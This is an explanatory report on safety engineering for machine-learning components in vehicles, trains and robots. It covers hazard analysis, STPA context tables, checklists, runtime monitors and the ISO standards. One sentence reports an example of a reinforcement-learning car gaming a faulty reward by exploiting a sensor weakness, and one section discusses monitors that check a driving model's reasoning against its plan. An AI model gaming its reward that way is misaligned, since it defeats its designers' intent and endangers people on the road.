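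The template also needs editing before use, since some countermeasures do not match their failures. For late data, Schmitt and colleagues recommend checking the data's integrity, accuracy and completeness, which does not address the delay. For a badly chosen algorithm, they recommend tuning its settings. They also make deployment the ninth step and validation the tenth. A team that followed this order literally would release the model before testing it on unseen data, although the deployment step includes performance thresholds to meet first.

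Five of the six authors work for Torc Robotics, which develops self-driving trucks, and the sixth works for the testing company TÜV Rheinland. They have practical experience of the problem, but also an interest in a form that assessors will accept. They suggest that a developer could use the template as a checklist and include it in a safety case as evidence that the team worked with "the highest level of rigor". That claim is premature, because they also write that someone still needs to demonstrate the method's benefits on an example.

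A general template can't list every condition that matters for a particular sensor. *Assessing the Safety of Intelligent Systems* (Carter, Chan and colleagues, Journal of System Safety, 2023) proposes a separate hazard analysis of the data, which the team would start before collecting any. The paper illustrates this with CV-HAZOP, a catalogue of 1,469 entries on what can go wrong in computer vision. If one high-risk entry is low sun shining into the lens, and the data set contains no such images, the team could generate synthetic ones or write a requirement for another part of the system, such as a radar. The team should tell the certification authority about any remaining gap.

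### Tasks that depend on the risk

A team can't examine every function with the same care. Under MIL-STD-882E, the US military's system safety standard, the amount of work required on a piece of software depends on how severe the harm it could contribute to is and how much control it has. Software that acts on its own is in control category 1, and software that only influences a decision is in category 4. Severity and control together determine a criticality index, where 1 requires the most work. *Functional Hazard Analysis and Subsystem Hazard Analysis of Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning Functions* (Nagy and Sivapragasam, 2021) explains this scheme and tries it on machine learning.

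Their test case is a fictional system based on real naval research. Two robots each carry a hazardous package to the same person. Near the destination, an image recognition network takes over the steering, finds the recipient and avoids obstacles. The network can be classified as follows:

1. *Severity.* Other people nearby look similar to the recipient, and Nagy and Sivapragasam count delivery to the wrong person as catastrophic.
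2. *Control.* If nothing else checks whom the robot has found, the network is autonomous, which puts it in category 1.
3. *Index.* Catastrophic severity and category 1 give an index of 1.
4. *Tasks.* At this level, the team must analyse the code itself, for example with a test method called modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC).

In MC/DC, testers show that each condition in a decision can change the outcome by itself. For example, if a lander cuts its engines only when it has a touchdown signal *and* is below 40 metres, three tests are enough: one with both conditions true, one with only the signal condition false, and one with only the altitude condition false.

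A network that recognises faces or profiles has no such list of conditions to test. Its code mostly multiplies and adds numbers, and a single photograph may run nearly every line. NASA's software assurance requirements include confirming that a project has addressed "100% code test coverage" for safety-critical components. For a trained network, a tester could probably reach full coverage in an afternoon without learning whether the robot can tell two people apart. Testing every possible input isn't realistic either. Even a 10-by-10 image with only black and white pixels has 2¹⁰⁰ possible versions, or about 10³⁰.

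Nagy and Sivapragasam conclude that, until better analysis methods exist, the most effective step is to give the network less control. For example, the package could have a lock that opens only when the recipient enters a code, which ordinary software checks. The network would be no better at recognising people, but its mistakes would be less likely to result in a wrong delivery. If the assessor accepts the lock as a redundant safeguard, the network moves to category 3 and the index becomes 2, which does not require code-level analysis.

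Moving from index 1 to index 2 is justified only if the safeguard is independent. An operator who approves each delivery by looking at the same blurred image as the network may make the same mistake. The tasks that remain at index 2 can also be difficult. The Navy's ordnance safety office wanted to know, among other things, what it means to analyse a design when "even the developer has limited understanding on how the neural network works", and that question still applies at index 2.

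For functions that still need machine learning, Nagy and Sivapragasam add questions to the standard analysis. They first give a function one point if developers built it from approximate data, such as simulations, and another if the training data are only a sample of the cases it will handle. Any function with at least one point needs extra scrutiny. Even a straight line fitted to a sample of measurements counts as AI under this test, which is broad but sensible because the line can also be wrong outside the sample. The team then has to explain why ordinary code would not work and why the function has to be autonomous, and say whether anyone independent will review the data. The team also answers questions about corrupted inputs, including whether the model needs extra training to handle them.

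In 2021, there was no official guidance on analysing the safety of machine learning functions. Carter and colleagues, whose work the US Army funded, later suggested replacements for the safety tasks that no longer make sense for a trained model. The team no longer has the detailed requirements from which programmers would normally write each part of the code, and tracing requirements to lines of code means little. They propose compensating with evidence that the data are correct, complete and representative, and that the model performs well on cases outside its training data. This seems a better use of a tester's time than measuring code coverage, but it is not the Army's official position.

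### Prompts for a safety case

UL 4600 is a safety standard for evaluating autonomous products such as self-driving cars. It lists the topics that a developer's safety case must address and the omissions that the developer must justify. Schmitt and colleagues summarise several of the points on machine learning, citing the 2019 edition:

- Testing procedures follow best practice for machine learning, with evidence of suitable engineering rigour (clause 8.5.2.2).
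- Training and testing use acceptable data (clause 8.5.3).
- The functions that depend on machine learning are acceptably robust to variation in the data.

None of these points contains a number, and Schmitt and colleagues complain that such standards do not prescribe specific techniques. But no single threshold would suit both a delivery robot and a lorry, so the developer has to define "acceptable" for the product and defend that choice. For a car that drives day and night, the developer might begin the argument about data by counting the images for each kind of lighting. An assessor can reject that argument if too few of the images were taken at night.

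The safety case should also name the variations that a robustness claim covers, including clothing, and give a result for each. SMIRK, the braking system described earlier, met its limit on missed pedestrians on average but exceeded it for the road worker. A developer who reported only the average could call the system "acceptably robust".

The rule about omissions is useful because it turns a gap into a claim that someone can check. A developer might leave snow out of the data because the car is not meant to drive in snow. This is a good reason only if something stops the car when it starts to snow, and the assessor can ask for the test that shows this. Without the rule, the missing snow might never have come up. The rule does not help with a condition that neither the developer nor the people who wrote the standard thought of.

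### What is a tick worth?

The usual objection to checklists is that a tick shows only that someone asked a question, not that the answer was right. For example, NASA's *Software Safety Process Audit Checklist* has a yes/no column beside items such as "Has a software safety requirements analysis been done?", and a contractor whose analysis overlooked the main hazard could truthfully answer yes. However, NASA intends this list for checking that a process exists and has separate requirements for the software itself.

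The Mars Polar Lander shows that the objection is serious. JPL's fault tree contained the right question, about a premature touchdown signal, but the engineers accepted the manufacturer's answer and did not investigate further.

Flight crews sometimes misuse or skip the normal checklist, even though their own lives depend on it. Degani and Wiener report in *Cockpit Checklists* that accident investigators often cite this as a major contributing factor. An engineer who fills in a safety checklist the day before a deadline has less at stake than a pilot, so there is little reason to expect more care.

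The usual ways to strengthen a checklist are to require evidence for each item, bring in an independent reviewer and add new items after incidents. Evidence probably helps most. Someone can simply answer yes to "Do the test data include night driving?", so a more useful question is "How many night-time images are there, and what share of pedestrians did the model miss in them?" The answer is two numbers, which may be wrong but which another engineer can check.

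An independent reviewer helps if they compare documents rather than just confirm that they exist. SMIRK's final verification was independent, but the testers checked one requirement against a looser limit than the written one. A reviewer could find this mismatch by comparing both documents, without expertise in neural networks.

Adding items after incidents keeps a checklist relevant, and Schmitt and colleagues recommend updating their template after failures in the field, but each addition makes the list longer. At two minutes per entry, reviewing all 1,469 entries of CV-HAZOP would take about 49 hours, and a tired reviewer is likely to start ticking entries without reading them. It would be better to use the full catalogue for planning the data and a short list for the final review, with more detailed questions for the functions that could do the most harm.

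Lutz and colleagues found that reviewers often can't answer a question at the requirements stage because the answer depends on a design that doesn't exist yet. This is another reason to use a checklist more than once. If the form has no "not yet known" column, reviewers will be tempted to tick yes.

### A short checklist for an ML component

The example checklist below is for a component such as a pedestrian detector. It is much shorter than AMLAS, which calls for 34 documents. Each question comes with the document that would prove the answer, and a reviewer who can't find the document should record the item as open.

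| Question | Document that would prove it |
|---|---|
| Does each limit on the model's errors follow from a tolerable level of risk? | The calculation from the hazard to the limit, with its assumptions |
| What does the system do when an image is missing, late or unlike the training data? | The interface specification and the results of tests with such images |
| Do the data cover every condition in the operating domain? | A table with the number of examples for each condition, and a reason for each gap |
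| Did the team keep the final test data out of training and tuning? | The record of who used which data set, and when |
| Does the model meet its limits for each group of people and each condition? | Test results for each group, with the number of independent trials |
| Are the limits in the test report the same as those in the requirements? | A line-by-line comparison by someone outside the team |
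| How often does another part of the system catch the model's misses? | Tests of that part on the cases the model missed |
| Can the operator go back to the previous version of the model? | The record of a practice run |
| Which tests did the team repeat after the last retraining? | The change record, with links to the affected hazards and requirements |
| Has every incident in use led to a new test or a recorded decision not to add one? | The incident log |

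SMIRK would fail at least three of these items: where the limits come from, results for each group, and whether the test report matches the requirements. An outsider can find all three problems because the team published its documents.

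## How are requirements checked against each other and against the running system?

A reviewer can find mismatched limits by comparing two documents. Rare situations in which a controller cannot meet two sensible requirements at once are harder to notice. If engineers write the requirements in a fixed form, a program can search for such contradictions before anyone builds the system. Engineers can also compare the requirements with the design and the training data. A trained model may still give a wrong answer in operation, so the running system needs checks too.

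### Every situation in one table

In his 2012 report on the train doors, Thomas formally defines an unsafe control action as a combination of four parts, (S, T, CA, C). S is the controller, T is the type (provided or not provided), CA is the control action, or command, and C is the context. One example is (door controller, provided, open the doors, the train is moving). A combination counts as an unsafe control action only if it leads to one of the listed hazards.

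A context is a set of variables, each with one value. For the command to open the doors, Thomas uses three variables with two values each: whether the train is moving, whether there is an emergency, and whether the train is in line with a platform. This gives 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 contexts. To judge when withholding the command is hazardous, he adds whether a person is in the doorway, which makes 16. Many contexts have the same answer, so all 16 fit in six rows. Hazard H-1 is closing the doors on a person, H-2 is opening them while the train is moving or away from a platform, and H-3 is trapping people in an emergency.

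| Train | Emergency | At a platform | Doorway | Contexts | Opening the doors | Not opening them |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moving | No | Either | Either | 4 | H-2 | Not hazardous |
| Moving | Yes | Either | Either | 4 | H-2 | Not hazardous, if passengers can reach another car |
| Stopped | Yes | Either | Either | 4 | Not hazardous | H-3 |
| Stopped | No | No | Either | 2 | H-2 | Not hazardous |
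| Stopped | No | Yes | Clear | 1 | Not hazardous | Not hazardous |
| Stopped | No | Yes | Person | 1 | Not hazardous | H-1 |

A program can generate the 16 contexts from the list of variables. The engineers then judge each one and add any timing limits.

In half of the third row's contexts, the train is away from a platform, where opening the doors is H-2 by definition. Thomas still marks the row as not hazardous because people have to get out. That is probably the right decision, but passengers could step out in front of another train. If the engineers entered H-2 here, the conflict check described below would flag the row, and someone would have to work out how to stop traffic on the next track.

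### Finding contradictions

Thomas then defines four statements, each of which is either true or false for a given command and context:

- HP: providing the command leads to a hazard.
- HNP: not providing the command leads to a hazard.
- FP: the system needs the command to do its job, such as letting passengers off.
- R: the controller is required to provide the command.

Three rules connect them. The arrow means that if the left side is true, the right side must be true as well.

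- HP ⇒ not R
- HNP ⇒ R
- FP ⇒ R

When a train has stopped at a platform with a clear doorway and no emergency, HP and HNP are false and FP is true, so the controller must open the doors. A program can work through the whole table this way and write the controller's requirements.

It fails where HP is true together with HNP or FP, because R would then have to be both true and false. Two further rules detect these cases:

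- HP ⇒ not HNP. If this fails, both giving and withholding the command are hazardous.
- HP ⇒ not FP. If this fails, the system can do its job only by creating a hazard.

Suppose a fire breaks out on a moving train. If the doors open, people may fall out (H-2), and if they stay shut, people are trapped (H-3). HP and HNP are both true, so no program for the door controller can be safe. The table above avoids this conflict only because Thomas assumes, in a note to the second row, that passengers can walk to another car. Keeping the doors shut then traps no one, so HNP is false. In his slides *Generating Executable Software Requirements through Hazard Analysis*, Thomas shows the conflict and resolves it with a design decision to move passengers to other cars, stop the train and only then open the doors.

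An assumption that removes a conflict should become a requirement with its own test. Here, the connecting doors must open during a fire, and the neighbouring cars must have enough room even when the train is full. A single-car train can't meet this requirement.

The slides also contain a more serious example, a valve that shuts off steam from a steam generator in a nuclear power plant. The context depends on whether each of three pipes or tubes has ruptured and whether the other cooling systems are adequate. In 7 of the 16 contexts, at least one has ruptured and the other cooling is inadequate. In these contexts, leaving the valve open may contaminate the plant's second water circuit, while closing it cuts off the only cooling that still works. Thomas suggests that leaving the valve open may be best until the operators find a solution. In his doctoral thesis, he says that nuclear experts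 should review such assumptions. He adds that a program could pick the lesser hazard if engineers had ranked the hazards, but that a design that deliberately causes a hazard is generally unacceptable.

Conflicts between safety and function are often more ordinary. For example, a train may be longer than the platform. Passengers in the last car need their doors to open, so FP is true, but that car is not at the platform, so HP is also true. The operator could lock those doors and tell passengers to walk forward, or stop using long trains on that line.

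An example from Thomas shows why it is worth rerunning the checks on the finished requirements. One requirement in his 2012 report is to open the doors whenever they are closing on a person and the train has stopped. This includes stops away from a platform, where his table lists opening the doors as hazardous, so the requirement breaks the rule HP ⇒ not R. In his thesis, he assumes that in this case the doors should stay shut and a crew member should come to help, because a trapped passenger might otherwise fall out. The error is harmless in a teaching example, but it occurred even though a software tool had generated the requirement.

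### When the camera cannot tell

The two-valued variables don't account for the fact that the controller may not know a variable's value, which matters a great deal for a learned component. In the slides, Thomas adds the value "unknown" to every variable and also allows the door to be partially open. His five variables then have 3 × 3 × 3 × 3 × 4 = 324 contexts.

Suppose a camera with a trained model watches the doorway. Just before departure, low sun shines into the lens and the model outputs "doorway unknown". As in the earlier example of the dirty sensor, the close command now has a conflict, because HP is true due to H-1 and HNP is true due to H-2. The same rule resolves it by holding the train until every door has closed. HNP then becomes false, and the controller can wait.

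Waiting creates a conflict between HP and FP because the doors must close for the train to keep to its timetable. Suppose the train has 20 doors and the model outputs "unknown" for 1 door in 1,000. If these outputs are independent, the train is held at 1 − 0.999²⁰, or about 2%, of its stops. Over a journey with 30 stops, the chance of at least one delay is about 45%. The operator would probably want another way to check the doorway, such as a pressure-sensitive door edge, because otherwise drivers will soon look for a way around the rule.

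### Comparing the requirements with the design

The simplest check looks for missing links. A program can list every hazard without an unsafe control action, every unsafe control action without a requirement, and every requirement without a test. It can also trace requirements back to find any that no longer belong to a hazard. Large projects can't realistically do this by hand. According to *A Scalable Framework for the Management of STPA Requirements* (2025), STPA produces up to a few thousand requirements for a system as complex as a helicopter operation, and engineers lack frameworks for managing and ranking them.

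A program can also compare the variables in the context table with those in the controller's process model. A door controller with no emergency signal would fail this check, as would the delivery drone that could not measure the wind.

Checking whether the software follows the requirements takes more work. *Automatic Analysis of Consistency between Requirements and Designs*, a dissertation, describes a tool that tests whether a detailed design allows exactly the same changes of state as the requirements. The tool found errors in the designs of existing systems. Abdulkhaleq, Wagner and Leveson (2015), in *A comprehensive safety engineering approach for software-intensive systems based on STPA*, combine testing with model checking, in which a program searches every state a model of the software can reach for one that breaks a requirement. *A Systematic and Semi-Automatic Safety-Based Test Case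 Generation Approach* (2016) adds rules that turn each unsafe control action, including its timing, into a software requirement. Engineers can produce test cases from these requirements.

Teams that never see each other's requirements can also write contradictory ones. For example, one team's feature might hold a car's brakes at a standstill while another team's cruise control commands it to move. *Tool-assisted hazard analysis and requirement generation based on STPA* (Suo, 2016) uses a tool to check whether such conflicts have a solution and to identify the decisions that several teams have to make together.

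Engineers can also use proof tools to find conflicts between requirements. In Event-B, a mathematical modelling language, they describe a system as a set of events and state the conditions, called invariants, that must always hold. The tool then generates a proof task for each event that could break an invariant. In *An STPA-based Formal Composition Framework for Trustworthy Autonomous Maritime Systems*, Dghaym, Hoang and colleagues apply Event-B and STPA to software that plans missions for uncrewed boats, submarines and aircraft. They explain that if two invariants conflict, engineers cannot complete the proof, which alerts them to the conflict.

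One of their requirements was that the vehicles on a mission must have the minimum capabilities for its tasks. The group first wrote this as an invariant, but the proof fails if an operator may withdraw a vehicle during a mission, because the condition can then stop being true. The group then required the minimum capabilities only at the start. The proof tool was useful because it exposed a question that the written requirement had hidden. But the new version is weaker, and someone still has to decide what the remaining vehicles should do if the only one with a camera leaves.

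A completed proof applies to the formal model, which may not match what people meant. *Dependability-Explicit Engineering with Event-B* (2012) lists as an open issue whether such a model adequately represents the written safety requirements.

### Comparing the requirements with the data

These methods work only on a design that people can write down as states and rules. For a trained network, the nearest equivalent is to compare the requirements with the training data. In a recent aviation example, the mismatch between the two was large.

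In *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (2026), Dario, Chenevier and colleagues trained a small network to find the runway in images taken during landing. The operating domain requires clear daylight, a fully visible runway with distinctive markings, and an aircraft inside a defined approach cone. The cone begins 3 nautical miles from the runway and allows, for example, up to 4 degrees of sideways deviation and 10 degrees of roll. They compared these limits with the recorded position and angle of the aircraft in a public data set of 12,212 synthetic training images. The aircraft was inside the cone in only 7,868 of them (64%).

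The group removed the rest and divided the images it kept by runway instead of at random, to keep near-copies of the training images out of the validation set. This left 6,410 training images of only 22 runways. An engineer checking completeness should therefore count runways as well as images. The data set has no information on weather or lighting, so the group could not check the requirement for clear daylight.

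### What a consistent set of requirements can still miss

Requirements can pass all of these checks and still be unsafe, because the checks use only the variables that the analysts chose. Thomas acknowledges that his method relies on people to find the relevant variables and values. For train doors, his thesis lists a left and a right platform sensor but places both under a single variable whose values are "aligned" and "not aligned". The table therefore cannot distinguish the platform side from the track side. A requirement to open the doors when the train is "aligned" passes every check, even though it allows the doors to open on the wrong side, as in the earlier example.

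A program also cannot determine from the table whether a sensor's report is true. If the camera reports "clear" while a child is standing in the doorway, the controller closes the doors as the requirements specify. Nobody can list in advance the images on which a trained model will make such a mistake.

### Checks on the running system

Engineers therefore add *runtime monitors*, which check the system while it runs. Some need no knowledge of the model. Dghaym and colleagues added a function that compares every mission plan with a map of no-go zones before the plan goes to the vehicles. The function is separate from the planner, so a developer can replace the planner with a more intelligent one and keep the check. The function checks only the plan, so a vehicle can still drift off its route.

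Perception is harder to monitor because there is often no simple rule for what the right answer should be. Dario and colleagues divide the monitors for learned components into three types and run one of each in sequence on the runway detector:

1. An *operating domain monitor* compares the aircraft's position and angle with the approach cone, using other sensors. It consists of explicit rules, so engineers can verify it like ordinary software.
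2. An *unfamiliar-input monitor* measures each image's brightness, colour saturation, amount of detail and number of edges. It rejects an image if any of these values is extreme compared with the training images.
3. A *model-error monitor* looks inside the network. It stores the range of internal values that occurred when the network was right, and rejects a detection whose values fall outside that range.

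The three monitors catch different problems. Fog is outside the stated operating domain, but the domain monitor checks only the cone and would accept a foggy image. The unfamiliar-input monitor might flag the image because it has few edges. If the fog is too light for that, the model-error monitor may still detect that the network is behaving unusually. None of the three is guaranteed to catch an error on an ordinary-looking image.

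Setting thresholds for an unfamiliar-input monitor always involves a compromise. If engineers set the threshold for each of the four measurements to reject the most extreme 1% of normal images, the whole monitor rejects between 1% and 4% of them, depending on how often the same images are extreme on several measurements.

Plausibility checks compare the model's output with physical limits or with a second sensor. If a pedestrian's position jumps 10 metres between two images taken a tenth of a second apart, at least one of the positions is wrong, because the person would have to be moving at 100 metres per second. Disagreement between sensors, such as a radar reporting an object where the camera reports an empty road, is also evidence of an error, but it doesn't show which sensor is wrong. These checks need little computation and are easy to explain, but comparing sensors can't reveal a person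 whom both miss.

Dario and colleagues judge a monitor by the dangerous images it rejects (safety gain), the dangerous images it accepts (residual hazard), and the good images it rejects (availability cost). Suppose a model is wrong on 100 of 1,000 images, and a monitor rejects 80 of those along with 45 of the 900 good ones. The safety gain is 80 images, the residual hazard is 20, and the availability cost is 45. If a developer reported only the safety gain, a monitor that rejected every image would get a perfect score.

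### How well do the monitors work?

Recent measurements suggest that monitors help, but not nearly enough to make up for a weak model. Zimmermann, Holzbach and Lerch (2026), in *Knowledge-Guided Failure Prediction*, tested several on YOLOv8, a newer relative of the detector in SMIRK. Their own monitor compares the detector's internal activity with how DINO, a general-purpose vision model, represents the same image. They trained it on photographs labelled by whether YOLOv8 had missed anyone, and set it to reject 5% of the images in which the detector had found everyone. The percentages below are the share of people whom YOLOv8 found in the images that each monitor accepted:

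| Test images | No monitor | Best unfamiliar-input monitor | Monitor trained on misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday photographs | 64.3% | 65.5% | 84.5% |
| Rain, snow and fog | 66.1% | 68.3% | 71.4% |
| Average of six unusual kinds of image | 29.1% | 32.8% | 34.2% |

The unfamiliar-input monitors hardly helped on everyday photographs. The detector mostly misses people there because they are small, partly hidden or in an odd pose, and such images are not unfamiliar. This is a good reason not to rely on an unfamiliar-input monitor alone. Zimmermann and colleagues point out that the comparison is somewhat unfair, because only their monitor learned from examples of misses. A simpler monitor that used the same labels but only DINO's representation of the image reached 69.1%.

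Even with the best monitor, the detector missed 15.5% of the people in accepted photographs. The monitor also rejected far more images than the 5% figure suggests, because that figure counts only images where nothing was wrong. The detector found 64.3% of all the people and 84.5% of those in accepted images. The people found in accepted images can't outnumber all the people found, so accepted images contained at most 64.3/84.5, or 76%, of all the people. At least 24% were therefore in rejected images, each of which would need a fallback in a car.

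The results for unusual images are much weaker. The paper's conclusion gives a figure of 85% for both familiar and new kinds of image, but the results show an average of 34.2% for the new kinds. These include cartoons and tattoos, which matter little for driving. In rain, snow and fog, which are more relevant, the monitor reduced the share of missed people from 33.9% to 28.6%. The group kept the same threshold for these images, so the false-alarm rate may no longer be 5%. It also did not measure how much running a second large model slows the system down.

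*Drive the Thoughts* (2026) tests a different kind of monitor on driving models that write out their reasoning before they plan a path. The monitor checks whether the planned path matches the reasoning. A model that writes that it will slow down for a cyclist and then plans to accelerate would fail this check. On 9 unsafe and 91 safe cases, conventional safety monitors that do not read the reasoning flagged between 0 and 4 of the unsafe cases. With so few cases, even 4 out of 9 is compatible with a true detection rate from 14% to 79%.

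The results in *Drive the Thoughts* suggest that a mismatch between the model's written reasoning and its planned path is a useful warning when the reasoning is reliable. But agreement between them is weak evidence of safety. If the model wrongly writes that the road is empty and plans to drive straight on, the two agree, but the car may still hit someone. The context table has the same weakness when the camera wrongly reports a clear doorway.

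At ten images a second, a monitor that rejects 5% of good images also raises 1,800 false alarms an hour. The system could wait for five alarms in a row before reacting. If false alarms were independent, five in a row would occur about once in 90 hours of driving, but like missed pedestrians they tend to come in runs, so it would happen much more often. A car travelling at 20 metres per second would also cover 10 metres during the half-second wait.

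### What should happen after an alarm?

An alarm is useful only if the system has a safe way to respond. Zimmermann and colleagues mention handing the decision to a human operator or carrying out a minimal risk manoeuvre, such as pulling over and stopping. The right fallback depends on the monitor, as these examples show:

| Check | Example | Possible fallback |
|---|---|---|
| Operating domain | Snow starts falling on a car approved only for dry roads | Slow down, and leave the road at the next safe place |
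| Unfamiliar input | The camera image looks unlike the training data | Reduce speed and rely on the radar |
| Plausibility over time | A pedestrian's position jumps 10 metres | Assume the more dangerous of the two positions until the next few images settle it |
| Second sensor | The radar detects an object and the camera does not | Treat the road as occupied |
| Runway detector | Any of the three monitors rejects the image | Ignore the detection, and abandon the landing if the crew cannot see the runway |

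A fallback is also a command, so it needs its own rows in the context table. Stopping the car may be right in a side street but hazardous in a motorway tunnel. Asking a driver to take over is hazardous if the driver has only two seconds to understand the situation. SMIRK's fallback of ignoring unfamiliar objects made it miss more pedestrians.

It is probably safest to treat every alarm as the value "unknown" instead of "nothing there". The conflict check then shows the contexts in which the system has no safe response, and the engineers can deal with them before release. Some solutions, such as a second sensor or a lower speed limit for the whole operating domain, will be expensive.

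### After an update or an incident

A new version of the model can invalidate a monitor even if nothing else changes. The model-error monitor on the runway detector stores the internal values of one network, and those values have no meaning for a retrained one. Zimmermann and colleagues' monitor learned which people one version of YOLOv8 misses, and a new version may miss different people. Both monitors need retraining and retesting after an update. The approach cone and the no-go zones can stay as they are because they do not depend on the model.

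Traceability limits how much of the analysis engineers have to repeat after a change, as Thomas demonstrates on a machine that treats tumours with a proton beam. The hazard of irradiating the wrong part of the body depends on the patient's position, which depends on where the table is and where the patient lies on it. If the hospital changes the mould that holds the patient still, the engineers can follow these links to the affected commands without repeating the analysis of the beam's energy.

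After an incident, the engineers must first check whether the context was in the table. If it was, either the judgement in that row was wrong or the system did not behave as required. For instance, the sensor may have reported the wrong value, in which case the incident should be added to the test data for both the model and the monitor. If the context was missing, the table needs a new variable or value. For the trapped bag strap described earlier, adding "something is caught in the door" as a yes-or-no variable increases the number of contexts from 16 to 32. The engineers then have to judge the new rows and draw up another table for the command to depart.

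## What do the vehicle and industrial safety standards ask of a learned component?

A developer can choose its own hazard analysis, tests and monitors, but an assessor usually judges the result against a published standard. The main safety standards for machinery and cars were developed before trained models were common in either. Committees have since added new documents alongside the old ones, so a company that puts a camera with a neural network into a car may now have three documents to follow.

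### What the older standards assume

IEC 61508, from the International Electrotechnical Commission, is the general standard for electronic systems that keep industrial equipment safe, such as a sensor that stops a press when a hand comes near. ISO 26262, from the International Organization for Standardization, adapts it to cars. Both cover *functional safety*, the part of safety that depends on these systems working correctly.

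Both standards also set the amount of work according to the risk. IEC 61508 has four safety integrity levels, SIL 1 to SIL 4, and ISO 26262 has automotive safety integrity levels (ASILs) from A to D. Engineers choose the ASIL by rating how severe the harm could be, how often the car is in a situation where it could happen, and how easily the driver could prevent it. The level determines which methods the standard recommends. *An Analysis of ISO 26262* (Salay, Queiroz and Czarnecki, 2017) notes that, for handling software errors, the standard highly recommends graceful degradation (carrying on with fewer functions) at ASIL C and D, but highly recommends independent parallel redundancy only at ASIL D.

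For random hardware failures, IEC 61508 sets a numerical limit for each safety integrity level (SIL). A SIL 3 function in continuous use must fail dangerously less than once in 10 million hours. Software errors are not random, so for software the standard lists design, review and test methods instead. These methods work if engineers have a complete specification and code that a reviewer can compare with it, but a trained network has neither. According to the ISO/IEC technical report *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024), mature functional safety standards do not deal with AI, and some explicitly forbid it.

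### Where ISO 26262 does not fit

Salay, Queiroz and Czarnecki reviewed the first edition of ISO 26262 (2011) and found five areas where machine learning causes problems.

ISO 26262 defines a hazard as a potential source of harm caused by malfunctioning behaviour. Salay and colleagues wanted a broader definition, because a driver who stops watching the road when the automatic steering usually works is in danger even though nothing has malfunctioned. They thought the existing definition could handle the odd behaviour of reinforcement learning, because there is a fault behind it. In their example, a faulty reward function penalises a car for driving too close to other vehicles, and the car learns to exploit a weakness in its sensors so that it no longer detects how close it is.

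They reasoned similarly about failures in general. A bad training set or a badly designed network can only raise the error rate, and most ordinary software also fails by producing wrong outputs, so the usual failure analysis should still apply. This is formally right, but it leaves out how the errors are distributed. SMIRK's misses occurred in runs and were concentrated on one figure, which an error rate alone would not show.

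Specification is a deeper problem. A requirement such as "identify pedestrians" can be traced to a hazard, but the training set takes the place of a more detailed specification. Salay and colleagues suspect that a complete specification is impossible, since people learn categories like "pedestrian" partly from examples. They recommend ordinary code for any function that engineers can fully specify, and partial specifications for the rest. For instance, a rule that pedestrians are less than 9 feet tall would filter out some false detections.

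They also advise against end-to-end systems, in which a single network turns camera images directly into steering commands. Such a system has no separate parts for a reviewer to examine, and retraining may change any structure that researchers find inside the network.

Finally, they checked the standard's 75 software techniques one by one. Of these, 34 apply to individual software units, and about 40% of the 34, or roughly 14, make no sense for a trained model, such as a ban on using the same variable name twice. Others, such as the code walkthrough, need adapting. Tests at the boundaries of the input range work unchanged, as does fault injection, which for a neural network can mean breaking links or changing weights at random. The highly recommended techniques that work unchanged are mostly those for the lower ASILs, so the standard is least useful for the highest-risk components.

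The 40% is one team's judgement, and it counts a naming rule the same as a major test method. Salay and colleagues' resulting proposal, that the standard should state the purpose of each technique instead of its details, has mattered more. For example, the naming rule exists to make code easier to understand, so the standard could require any accepted way of improving clarity.

*Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software* (2018) continued this work by adapting each software requirement in ISO 26262 to supervised learning (training on labelled examples). ISO instead put most of the new material in separate documents. The second edition of ISO 26262 came out in 2018, and the working draft of the third, *Road vehicles — Functional safety*, still addresses only hazards caused by malfunctioning behaviour.

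### Harm without a fault

ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022), better known as ISO 21448 or SOTIF, covers the functional insufficiencies that ISO 26262 leaves out. These may be in the specification, for example if nobody decided what the car should do when a police officer waves it through a red light, or in performance, for example if a camera cannot detect someone in a dark coat at night. The standard excludes cyberattacks, as well as established functions such as airbags, for which engineers already have trusted methods.

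The standard sorts driving situations by whether the developers know about them and whether the car's behaviour in them is hazardous. The examples here are illustrative:

| | Not hazardous | Hazardous |
|---|---|---|
| **Known** | A pedestrian crosses a dry road in daylight, and the car brakes. | Low sun blinds the camera. The developers change the design or restrict the operating domain, then test again. |
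| **Unknown** | Nobody thought of a pedestrian on stilts, but the detector recognises one. | Nobody thought of a pedestrian carrying a large mirror, and the detector misses one. |

The aim is to make the groups of known and unknown hazardous situations small enough that the remaining risk is acceptable. Developers look for unknown hazardous situations through analysis, simulation and driving. Each one they find moves into the known group, and they then deal with it.

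How much test driving improves safety depends on how failures are spread across unknown situations. Suppose 1,000 situations can each make the car fail, and each comes up once in 100 million kilometres. The car then meets one of them every 100,000 kilometres on average, so a test fleet that drives 300,000 kilometres will find about three. If the engineers fix all three, 997 remain and the car is hardly any safer. If a single situation caused all the failures at the same overall rate, the fleet would have a 95% chance of finding it, and one fix would solve the problem. Learned perception seems closer to the case with many rare situations.

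ISO 21448 also covers reasonably foreseeable misuse, which partly addresses the complaint about inattentive drivers. Salay and colleagues had warned that misuse may be too simple a category, because a driver who gradually loses skill by relying on automation isn't misusing anything. The standard has little on machine learning, for which Simkin (2023), in *AI and Functional Safety*, lists a section in one annex.

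### How ISO/PAS 8800 derives requirements

*Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (ISO/PAS 8800, 2024) applies to AI in mass-produced road vehicles other than mopeds. It is a publicly available specification (PAS), which ISO can issue with less agreement than a full international standard requires. It focuses on machine learning but does not cover the details of particular methods, such as deep neural networks.

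BSI, the British standards body, published a worked example a month later. Its author is Richard Hawkins, also the first author of AMLAS. Hawkins (2025), in *Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for machine learning (ML) components*, restates the requirements phase by phase. On deriving them, the developer has to do the following:

1. Take the safety requirements that the vehicle-level analysis, under ISO 26262 and ISO 21448, has allocated to the AI system.
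2. Define the input space. This includes the operating domain, such as roads and weather, and the technical form of the input, such as image size and resolution.
3. Refine the requirements. Each refined requirement must trace either to an allocated requirement, an assumption or a critical scenario, or to a possible cause of a functional insufficiency.
4. Justify why the refined requirements are enough to achieve the allocated ones, or to prevent or mitigate the insufficiencies.
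5. Report to the vehicle's developers any requirement that the AI system does not fully meet, or meets only in part of the input space.

The fourth step resembles the satisfaction argument that Shahbeigi and Hawkins found missing from most published methods. The fifth is useful because the vehicle team can compensate only for failures it knows about. If the team is told that the detector fails in dense fog, it can add a sensor or keep the car off foggy roads.

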